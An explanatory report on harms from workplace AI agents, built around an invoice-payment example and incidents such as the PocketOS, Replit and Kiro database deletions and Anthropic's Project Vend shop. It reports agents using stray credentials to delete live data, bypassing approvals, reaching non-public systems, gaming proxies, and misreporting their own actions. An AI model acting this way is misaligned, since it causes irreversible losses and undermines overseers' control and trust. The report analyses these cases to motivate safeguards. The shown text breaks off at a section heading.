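# Sources of harm in workplaces with advanced autonomous AI systems

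## What an AI agent at work is, and three ways it can do harm

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through a task in steps. It plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write and change program code, answer customers and extract figures from documents, and some use them to pay bills. A chatbot's wrong answer usually harms the firm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a file or make a payment by mistake, and this may happen before anyone has checked its work.

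AI agents in workplaces can do harm in three ways. One agent can do damage by itself. A person and an agent can work together badly, for instance when the person approves what the agent proposes without reading it. Several agents can coordinate badly, so that one builds on another's mistake. In handling invoices from suppliers, for example, the same trivial error can lead to harm in any of these ways.

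### The loop and its parts

Suppose an accounts department gives an agent a standing instruction to process the invoices that came in overnight and pay the ones that are due. The language model receives this instruction and a list of the tools it may use. It first outputs a request to open the invoice mailbox. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns a list of forty messages to the model as new input. The model then requests the first attachment, picks out the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the supplier in the accounting system, compares the invoice with the purchase order and submits a payment. The software returns the bank's confirmation as further input, and the agent goes on to the second invoice.

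Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. If an attachment will not open, the agent can try another program or ask the supplier for a fresh copy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, do not count a system without a loop as an agent. They also caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and does not imply human-like understanding.

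The model is only one part of the agent. The software that runs the loop, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input. Other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services. The invoice agent's tools are the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's payment interface.

Each of these tools requires credentials, meaning the logins, keys and permissions that give the agent access. Credentials set a firm limit on the damage an agent can do, which instructions cannot. A model may misapply the instruction "Pay only what is due", but a bank login capped at $1,000 per transfer blocks any larger transfer regardless of what the model outputs.

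Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that carries over from one session to the next. A note might record, for example, that a certain supplier sends two copies of every bill. If the note were wrong, the agent would repeat the error each month until somebody found it.

Finally, approval points are the steps where the agent must wait for a person to accept or refuse an action. The harness can enforce them, so the company decides where they go. Here, the company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for.

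### Autonomy is an interval

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's autonomy by how much it completes between one point of human involvement and the next. This is more practical than the common view of autonomy as an ability that newer models have more of. If a clerk must approve each payment, an invoice agent makes only one payment between checks. If the clerk instead reads a summary every Friday, the same agent makes about two hundred payments between checks, at forty invoices a day.

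The company sets this interval when it deploys the agent, and the model is the same whatever the interval. In one office, the agent can read the mailbox and the ledger, but it only produces a list of proposed payments, which a clerk checks and types into the bank's website. In another office, the same model has the bank login, makes the payments itself, and reports on Fridays. If the agent misreads a total, the clerk in the first office spends a minute correcting it. The same mistake costs the second office money, and may do so several times before Friday if it comes from the layout of one supplier's invoices.

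An agent's autonomy and its access are set separately, though they tend to increase together. An agent with read-only permission cannot make payments, even if it runs unattended for a week. An agent with full access to the bank account could do much more, but if it needs approval before every transfer, it can act only briefly without a check. The worrying combination is wide access and long periods without checks.

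Wang and colleagues give two real cases. In February 2023 a journalist spent two hours with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him, and he could close the window at any time. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a company founder, who found out only after the deletion was complete. The products and their models differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of autonomy, but it does show that the interval removes the chance to see an action coming and stop it.

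Failures can still occur when the interval between points of user involvement is short, however. The same study sorted 695 reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. Between the two levels, the failures differed in their form, how far they reached and whether anyone could undo them. The study used only two levels because incident reports seldom record what approvals a system required. At low autonomy the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, while at high autonomy the agent went ahead by itself between points of user involvement. Finer scales of autonomy exist, but public incident records don't contain enough detail to apply them.

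### Automation and augmentation

A second distinction is between automation, where the agent does the task without a worker, and augmentation, where the agent helps a worker who still does the task. An agent that pays bills overnight is automation, while one that reads the bills and fills in a payment form for a clerk to check and send is augmentation. One department may well do both, paying routine bills automatically and sending disputed ones to a clerk with the agent's notes.

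*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) argues that augmentation is not necessarily safe just because a person stays involved. The researchers used a language model to generate thousands of risk scenarios from descriptions of real job tasks. Under automation, the scenarios pointed mainly to harm to the organisation, such as failed operations and lost money, while under augmentation they pointed mainly to harm to workers, above all the gradual loss of their skills and of their ability to oversee the agent. Workers in ten occupations judged a sample of the scenarios plausible. The scenarios indicate where to look for harm, but their proportions should not be read as rates of actual harm. Still, the contrast makes sense for the invoice clerk. If the agent pays invoices alone, the company bears the loss from a bad payment. If the clerk spends two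 years accepting forms that the agent has filled in, she may no longer be able to spot a bad one.

### One wrong figure, three routes to harm

An agent could make a small error in reading a cleaning contractor's bill. The contractor charges by the hour, so the purchase order names no fixed total. The charge for March is $4,800, but the bill also lists February's $4,500 as outstanding, because the contractor printed it a day before the company's February payment arrived. The agent takes its figure from the total at the bottom, which is $9,300, although the company owes only $4,800.

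**The agent pays on its own.** It has the bank login, and the company doesn't require approval for payments under $10,000. The agent submits $9,300, the bank confirms the transfer, and the agent continues to its next step. The observing step reveals no problem because the bank's confirmation shows only that the money moved, not whether the company owed it. Reid and colleagues attribute agents' strength in software engineering to the fact that a program can often check the output and errors surface quickly. They expect agents to struggle where checking takes a qualified person's judgement. Accounts work is somewhere in between. In this case, someone discovers the overpayment when reconciling the accounts at the end of the month, and the company has to ask the contractor for its $4,500 back. Whether the payment can be reversed now depends on the contractor.

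**A clerk approves the payment without checking.** This time the agent waits for approval. The clerk's screen shows the supplier, the amount, the due date and a note that the bill agrees with the purchase order. The note is accurate, but it leaves out February's payment, which is recorded on another screen. The clerk has already seen thirty payments that morning, all of them correct, and she approves this one too. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on automated recommendations, which found that people whose job is to check the output come to accept it without proper scrutiny. This tendency is usually called automation bias. The harm happened because both the agent and the clerk failed. The arrangement was formally augmentation, but by then the agent was in effect doing the whole task.

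**A second agent treats the wrong figure as verified.** At this company, one agent reads invoices and enters the details in a shared record, and another pays whatever the record lists as "checked". The first agent enters $9,300 and marks the bill as checked after comparing only the supplier's name and the order number. The second agent's instructions define "checked" as meaning that the amount is right. It never receives the invoice, so it cannot check the figure, and it pays. A third agent, which tracks suppliers' prices, concludes that the contractor's bill has doubled since February and recommends a replacement.

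That last arrangement is a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents whose actions or outputs affect one another. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects what another does or knows, including a shared file. The example went wrong at the handoff, the passing of a task or information from one agent to another, where the word "checked" changed its meaning. In some of the tightly limited customer-service and document systems that Reid and colleagues learned of from industry, the first agent passes on the original material in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. If the paying agent had received the invoice, it might have found the February balance.

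A safeguard against one source of harm can expose the company to another. The obvious fix after the first overpayment is to add an approval point, which creates the conditions for the second. If the company then decides that the clerk is the weak link and replaces her with a checking agent, it creates the conditions for the third.

Real incidents often combine the sources too. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, given a bug to fix, ran with an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and knocked out an Amazon cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The agent took the damaging action, but people had set up the access it inherited, and the human check that should have caught the change did not operate, so neither the agent nor supervision alone explains the outage. Combinations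 are common with several agents as well. Reid and colleagues observe that many, though not all, of the multi-agent failures they examine pass on or amplify a failure that began in a single agent.

### How far companies use agents

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who is surveyed. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, report that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures can overstate how widely agents are used within firms, because a firm counts as scaling if it does so anywhere. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the same survey, says that 12 percent of respondents report scaling agents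 in IT, the highest of any function, and 3 percent in manufacturing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI of any kind, not only agents, at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

What firms allow agents to do matters more for harm than whether they have any. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 senior leaders at large organisations that already use agents. Of these, 21 percent let agents initiate financial transactions, and 41 percent let them make or approve material business decisions. British financial firms look far more cautious. In a survey by their regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 percent of respondents had deployed agents but only 2 percent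 had deployed any with broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10 percent expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

The two surveys do not necessarily conflict. EY's respondents come from 17 sectors and 25 countries, and an agent that "initiates" a transaction may still have to wait for a person to release it. The British sample is also small. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe only the firms that took part. Both surveys rely on what firms report about themselves. Together, they suggest that agents are now common in large companies, but that only a minority of companies let agents move money unsupervised, and that few do so where regulators watch closely.

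Connected agents are less common still. In a Deloitte survey reported by Inc. Russia, about 15 percent of 501 executives described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, found that companies have many agents but rarely connect them by design. They noted two exceptions: coding products already start extra "worker" agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and different employees' assistants can end up working in the same document, calendar or codebase by accident. A company's agents can therefore affect one another even if the company never decided to build a multi-agent system.

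## Agents that take damaging actions nobody asked for

The invoice agent that overpaid the cleaning contractor was doing its assigned job badly. Agents have done more damage by acting outside their assigned jobs. In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database or system during ordinary technical work without being asked to. No outsider had planted an instruction in any of these cases, and the access the agents used allowed the deletions.

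### From an obstacle to a deletion

Suppose an AI agent is processing an invoice, and the accounting system won't save it because the supplier's record is damaged. The agent has no instructions about supplier records, but it can't finish until this record works. The model outputs a plan to delete the record and create a new one, but the agent's login doesn't allow that. The agent searches the shared drive, finds a file containing an administrator's password, logs in with it and deletes the record, which also erases the supplier's payment history. All this takes a few seconds. The clerk finds out a week later, when the supplier calls to ask about a missing payment.

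The harm could happen only because the agent met an obstacle, chose a fix outside its task, had the access to carry it out, and acted before a person could object. Obstacles are unavoidable in real work, so prevention has to involve stopping agents from choosing such fixes, restricting their access, or making them pause so that a person can object.

An agent that wipes a system to fix a problem is doing what programmers often do to test systems, which hold nothing they need to keep. Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people do this. On a live system, the same command destroys data that people need, and an agent may have little information about which kind of system it is working on. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article for his employer, the cloud-hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own interface treats test and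 live systems alike, and that a person knows the difference anyway but an agent often does not.

Agents doing other kinds of work can also exceed their permissions when they meet obstacles. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an internal model had trouble finding public statistics for its research and then accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached personal information or credentials.

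### Why a rule in the prompt is not a barrier

Telling an agent not to take damaging actions makes them less likely but not impossible. Companies put rules like "Never delete anything without asking" in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts. The model also receives the task, the files it has opened and the error messages as text. It uses all of this text to compute how likely each possible continuation is, and its output comes from the likely ones. The rule makes a delete command less likely, and developers also train models to give such rules extra weight. But a run of error messages that a deletion would clear up can make the command more likely again.

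Software outside the model enforces an agent's permissions. When the agent sends a delete request to a database, the server checks whether the credential sent with the request allows deletion, and rejects the request if it doesn't. Even if the model has produced an excellent argument for deleting the data, that argument has no effect on the check.

Enforced limits also have weaknesses. They apply to a credential and not to the agent, so the damage an agent can do depends on the broadest credential it can find, even if the company gave it a narrow one. A server also has no way to check whether a permitted request is sensible. In all three cases below, the deletion went through because the infrastructure's settings allowed it.

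### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost its database on Friday 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. About 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, which the web-hosting firm ETC Maryland has reproduced. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its side in Abdelwahab's article.

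The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch: a login or key was not the one the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request in place of a username and password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway's server deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

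Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that PocketOS did not know the token could delete data, and that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that this token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available, and that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single project and environment. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear which one to pick.

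However, a narrower token of the kind he describes might not have protected the database. Those tokens differ in how much of an account they give access to, but he mentions no difference in the actions they allow. If the web domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service's environment could presumably have deleted its volume too. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

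Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. When people came to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

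Early reports, such as The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, described lasting gaps in the data. That was accurate when Crane first wrote, but on 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes this post and describes the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. A later report, The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, puts the recovery on Sunday evening but says a three-month gap remained. That claim probably comes from Crane's first post, since the two parties with direct knowledge both reported a recovery and neither mentioned a remaining gap. Most likely, PocketOS lost its recent data for about two days and then got it back.

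It got the data back because Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Crane did not mention these in his first post, and customers should not count on them. When another customer posted about a deleted database in *Database Recovery*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the company's automated reply was that it does not recover data lost through users' own actions.

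Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. The same safeguard would have made the rescue unnecessary, but it did not cover deletions that a program requested directly. At least one employee knew of this gap and explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer lost a volume on 13 April, that direct deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway's notice of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), announced that direct deletions now also take 48 hours to become final, and cited the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Railway also delays deleting the backups. An agent with the same token could still send the same request, but the customer would have two days to cancel it.

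### What the agent's "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied with what he called a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This reply made the case famous, and some experts treated it as evidence. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, calls the explanation revealing because the agent "articulated that it guessed".

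But the model generated the confession the same way it generated the rest of its output. It received an angry question and the history of the session, and an apologetic list of broken rules is a likely continuation of that text. The model had no record of the computation that led to the delete command, only the text of the session. Futurism rightly cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

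Railway confirms the request, the token and the deletion, but no comparable evidence supports the part of the story about guessing. It is also less clear than it seems which rules the agent broke. One rule quoted at length in the confession forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the deletion was not a git command. Whether the agent broke that rule depends on how broadly one reads it, and this ambiguity is another weakness of rules in prompts.

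To find out why the agent deleted the volume, an investigator would have to run the same situation many times, remove the credential mismatch in some runs and the rules in others, and count the deletions. Neither Crane nor Railway reports doing this.

### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, and that it took data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The database carried out the agent's commands, so whatever form the freeze took, it did not remove the agent's ability to make changes.

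Replit likewise chose to block its agent's access to live data instead of relying on an instruction to leave it alone. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, to prevent such deletions "categorically". He also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

The agent's output after the deletion wrongly stated that Lemkin could not roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried, and the rollback worked. The Stack suggested that he should have read the documentation before accepting the agent's word, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. A user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data, so anyone in this position should check the provider's own recovery tools first. The agent's output also attributed the deletion to panic after some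 database queries returned no results. The empty results may well have been the obstacle in this case, but there is no better evidence for the panic than for the guess in the PocketOS case.

### Kiro: two accounts of inherited permissions

The Kiro outage of December 2025 is harder to assess, because Amazon and some of its employees explain it differently.

Four unnamed people gave the Financial Times the employees' version, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro carry out changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as its fix. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally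 require. Wang and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which Kiro bypassed the approval rule. If the Financial Times is right, there was no check in place to bypass.

Amazon responded in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It stressed that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

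The two sides also disagree about a second outage, which employees attributed to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told GeekWire that it happened outside AWS. Too little information about it is public to draw any lessons.

Amazon's and the employees' accounts of the December outage agree more than their tone suggests. In both, an agent used an engineer's wide permissions without an effective second check. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro selected the deletion. The accounts differ on which of these facts to call the cause, and so they imply different remedies. On Amazon's account, a company should correct the faulty role and review everybody's changes to live systems, with no special rules for agents. The employees' account implies that this would not be enough, because an agent should not have an engineer's permissions even when the engineer's role is set up correctly.

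The employees have the stronger argument. A company that lets an engineer delete a live system relies on the engineer to judge when to do so, and an agent that inherits the engineer's permissions does not get that judgement with them. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. That would weaken the employees' argument if it held up, but neither side has published figures. Both sides also have reasons to favour their own account. Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, and Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that staff were already sceptical of a company goal that 80 percent of developers use AI for coding every week. The peer review that Amazon introduced makes sense whichever account is right.

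### A deletion without an obstacle

In autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes "by accident" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). He recovered the files because the storage service Dropbox had copies. Baude told the story under his own name, so it is better attested than most, though it is still one person's account. The case does not fit the pattern, because he mentions no obstacle and no misguided attempt to fix one, and the deletion may simply have been a slip. Even so, the agent could delete files when its task only required it to edit some.

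### What would have broken the chain

The table shows the likely effect of seven safeguards on the three main cases. These judgements are based on the published accounts and assume that each safeguard works as intended.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | PocketOS | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access | Railway refuses the request, if the token can only change domains | The agent cannot alter live data | The agent cannot delete the live environment |
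| Separate identity for the agent | Access | Little effect while other tokens lie within reach | Probably little effect | The agent does not inherit the engineer's permissions |
| Short-lived credentials | Access | The stored token has probably expired | No effect, as the agent's access was current | No effect if the engineer's access was current |
| Test system cut off from the live one | Access | Prevents the loss if no live token is within reach | The agent can delete only test data | A trial run could reveal the outage first |
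| Delayed deletion | The missing pause | Crane cancels the deletion the same day | Much the same result as the rollback | Might shorten the outage |
| Separate backups | Size of the loss | PocketOS restores a recent copy itself | Little effect, as the rollback worked | Little effect, as nobody reported lost data |
| Second person's sign-off | The missing pause | The request waits | The deletion waits | The change waits |

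Least privilege, giving an agent only the access its current task needs, is the only safeguard in the table that would have stopped all three deletions without anyone paying attention at the time. But somebody has to work out in advance what each task requires, and an agent that unexpectedly needs more access has to stop until a person grants it. People choose wide access because it avoids this trouble. Abdelwahab says the PocketOS token came from "the path of least resistance". Least privilege also works only if the provider offers sufficiently narrow permissions.

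An agent with a separate identity has its own account instead of using an employee's. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends this in ITPro, along with minimal permissions and a live record of what the agent does. Check Point sells security products, but the advice fits the Kiro case well. A separate account also lets a company block the agent without blocking the engineer. However, the company has more accounts to set up and review, and the benefit is lost if the agent can read a file where somebody has left another key.

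Short-lived credentials reduce that danger, since a key that expires within hours is useless to an agent that finds it a month later. Railway now offers agents a connection of this kind. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may work on, and no token stays on the computer. But a long task may fail halfway if its credential expires, and renewing the credential automatically brings back part of the risk. An agent can also misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

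A separate test system means paying for a second database and keeping it realistic without copying customers' private details into it. The test system also has to be truly separate from the live one. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a developer's claim that an agent, while clearing out a test copy, followed folder links back to the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them. The evidence is weak because the claim comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but such folder links are an ordinary feature of Windows.

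Delayed deletion has only minor drawbacks. The provider has to store the data for two more days, and a company that must erase something immediately needs another way to do it. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but a company might not notice that an old archive is missing for months. Delayed deletion also doesn't help with unwanted payments and emails, which take effect outside the system.

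Backups require storage and testing. They should be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, and somebody should practise restoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how a Swedish production team lost a finished season of a competition show. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". Either way, the backup system had failed, and the team had to edit the season again from the raw footage.

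A second person's sign-off takes the most time, and overnight there may be nobody to ask. Users also switch approval requests off. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, argues that the PocketOS team did this. Its reasoning is that Cursor asks before each action through an outside company's tools unless the user has exempted the tool. Other users switch approval requests off without realising it. Mint reports that Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and sent the buyer the reviewer's address. The reviewer had set the permission to "Always" and thought Muse would still ask him about offers.

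Crane proposed putting the confirmation on the provider's side, for example as a text message that the agent cannot answer. Railway chose the 48-hour delay instead. Many of its customers run scripts that send requests unattended, and a compulsory confirmation would stop those scripts, while a delay would not.

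## Mistakes and misdirected goals on long tasks

The agents that deleted databases did most of their damage in a single step. An agent working for hours or months can also do harm gradually, as small errors add up or the work stops serving its purpose.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step spoils the job. If the outcome of one step does not change the odds of the next, the chance of finishing correctly is pⁿ. An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right therefore has about a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step job correctly, and about a 13 percent chance for a 200-step job.

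Correcting errors makes a large difference. If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and corrects 80 percent of those errors, 0.2 percent of steps leave an error behind. The chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors is then about 82 percent (0.998¹⁰⁰). In this calculation, the result is the same as if the agent made one-fifth as many errors and corrected none.

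Real errors are not independent, however, because one error can make the next more likely. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment on language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which a record of a failed tool call raised the probability of the model repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. Those models are far smaller than the ones behind most commercial agents, so the numbers may not carry over.

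Errors can also cluster because they share a cause, such as the layout of one supplier's invoices. More batches may then succeed than pⁿ predicts, because batches without that supplier's invoices may all be free of errors, while the bad batches contain many errors each. The formula explains why long jobs are hard, but a company should not use it to forecast its own losses.

An agent is more likely to correct an error that produces an error message than one that silently leaves a wrong figure in a record. Woo and colleagues tested software that restates a failed tool call to the model and adds a sentence of advice, such as to retry or to stop and tell the user. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the software raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another 24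 tasks, which included silently corrupted data as well as visible failures, the researchers measured no gain.

An agent's attempt to fix a problem can cause new harm. If a bank's reply to a payment request never arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it sends the request again, it may pay the supplier twice. It should check the payment's status with the bank before resending the request.

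### When every step works but the job is wrong

The calculation assumes that the agent is doing the right job. A manager might tell the invoice agent to "clear the overdue invoices", meaning pay them, and the agent might misread this and mark them all as closed. No step produces an error message, the suppliers remain unpaid, and the list of overdue invoices, which would have revealed the problem, is now empty.

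An agent can also satisfy a measure of success while defeating its purpose. Companies often cannot measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, a figure that usually rises and falls with it. La Malfa and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a diagnostic agent that is optimised for the number of cases it handles and puts off the difficult ones. In another of their examples, a quality-control agent maximises its defect-detection score by classifying every item as defective, which halts production. A proxy works as long as people raise it by doing the job well, but an agent may find an easier way to raise it.

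An agent can also drift slowly from its own rules. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reassess the employee. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

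Such lapses probably happen because a model works only from its context window, the limited amount of text it can receive at once. Older text drops out as new messages arrive. A rule may still be in the agent's notes, but it has no effect until the agent or its harness retrieves it. Andon Labs saw something similar at a café in Stockholm, where its agent Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who suspected that records of past orders had dropped out of the context window.

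Finally, an agent can report work as done when it is not. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a business conference, and about 25 Fortune editors and reporters sent it requests. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. A completion report, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is only generated text, but later steps may rely on it once it is in the agent's notes.

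### Project Vend: a shop run by an agent

All four failures occurred in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which the company and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, message customers on Slack and email Andon Labs. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which were to "generate profits" and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

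The first phase, in spring 2025, lasted about a month, according to VentureBeat. Claudius issued numerous discount codes to customers who simply asked for them on Slack, then let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

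Anthropic does not say how much the shop lost in total, but it attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

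Claudius also made false statements about its own actions. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the episode.

It tentatively attributes the discounts to the way developers train models like Claude to be helpful assistants, which may make an agent running a shop too ready to grant customers' requests. This explanation fits the errors better than a lack of ability does, since Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful goods.

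### What the second phase improved

For the second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, check prices in a web browser, track customers and orders, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to make each purchase. Anthropic also added a "chief executive" agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets for Claudius, and an agent named Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise.

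The business improved. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the project expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Clothius also did well, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

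The chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up only part of the revenue from a sale, while these refunds and credits gave up all of it, so the number of discounts alone was a misleading proxy for the chief executive's success. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the chief executive.

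Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so its figures cannot show how much each change contributed. Some of the improvement may also reflect an easier test, because the customers, who were employees, grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Claudius still misjudged unusual requests. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour. It had no authority to offer the job, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected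 the actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to reverse this.

### The newsroom test and the later shops

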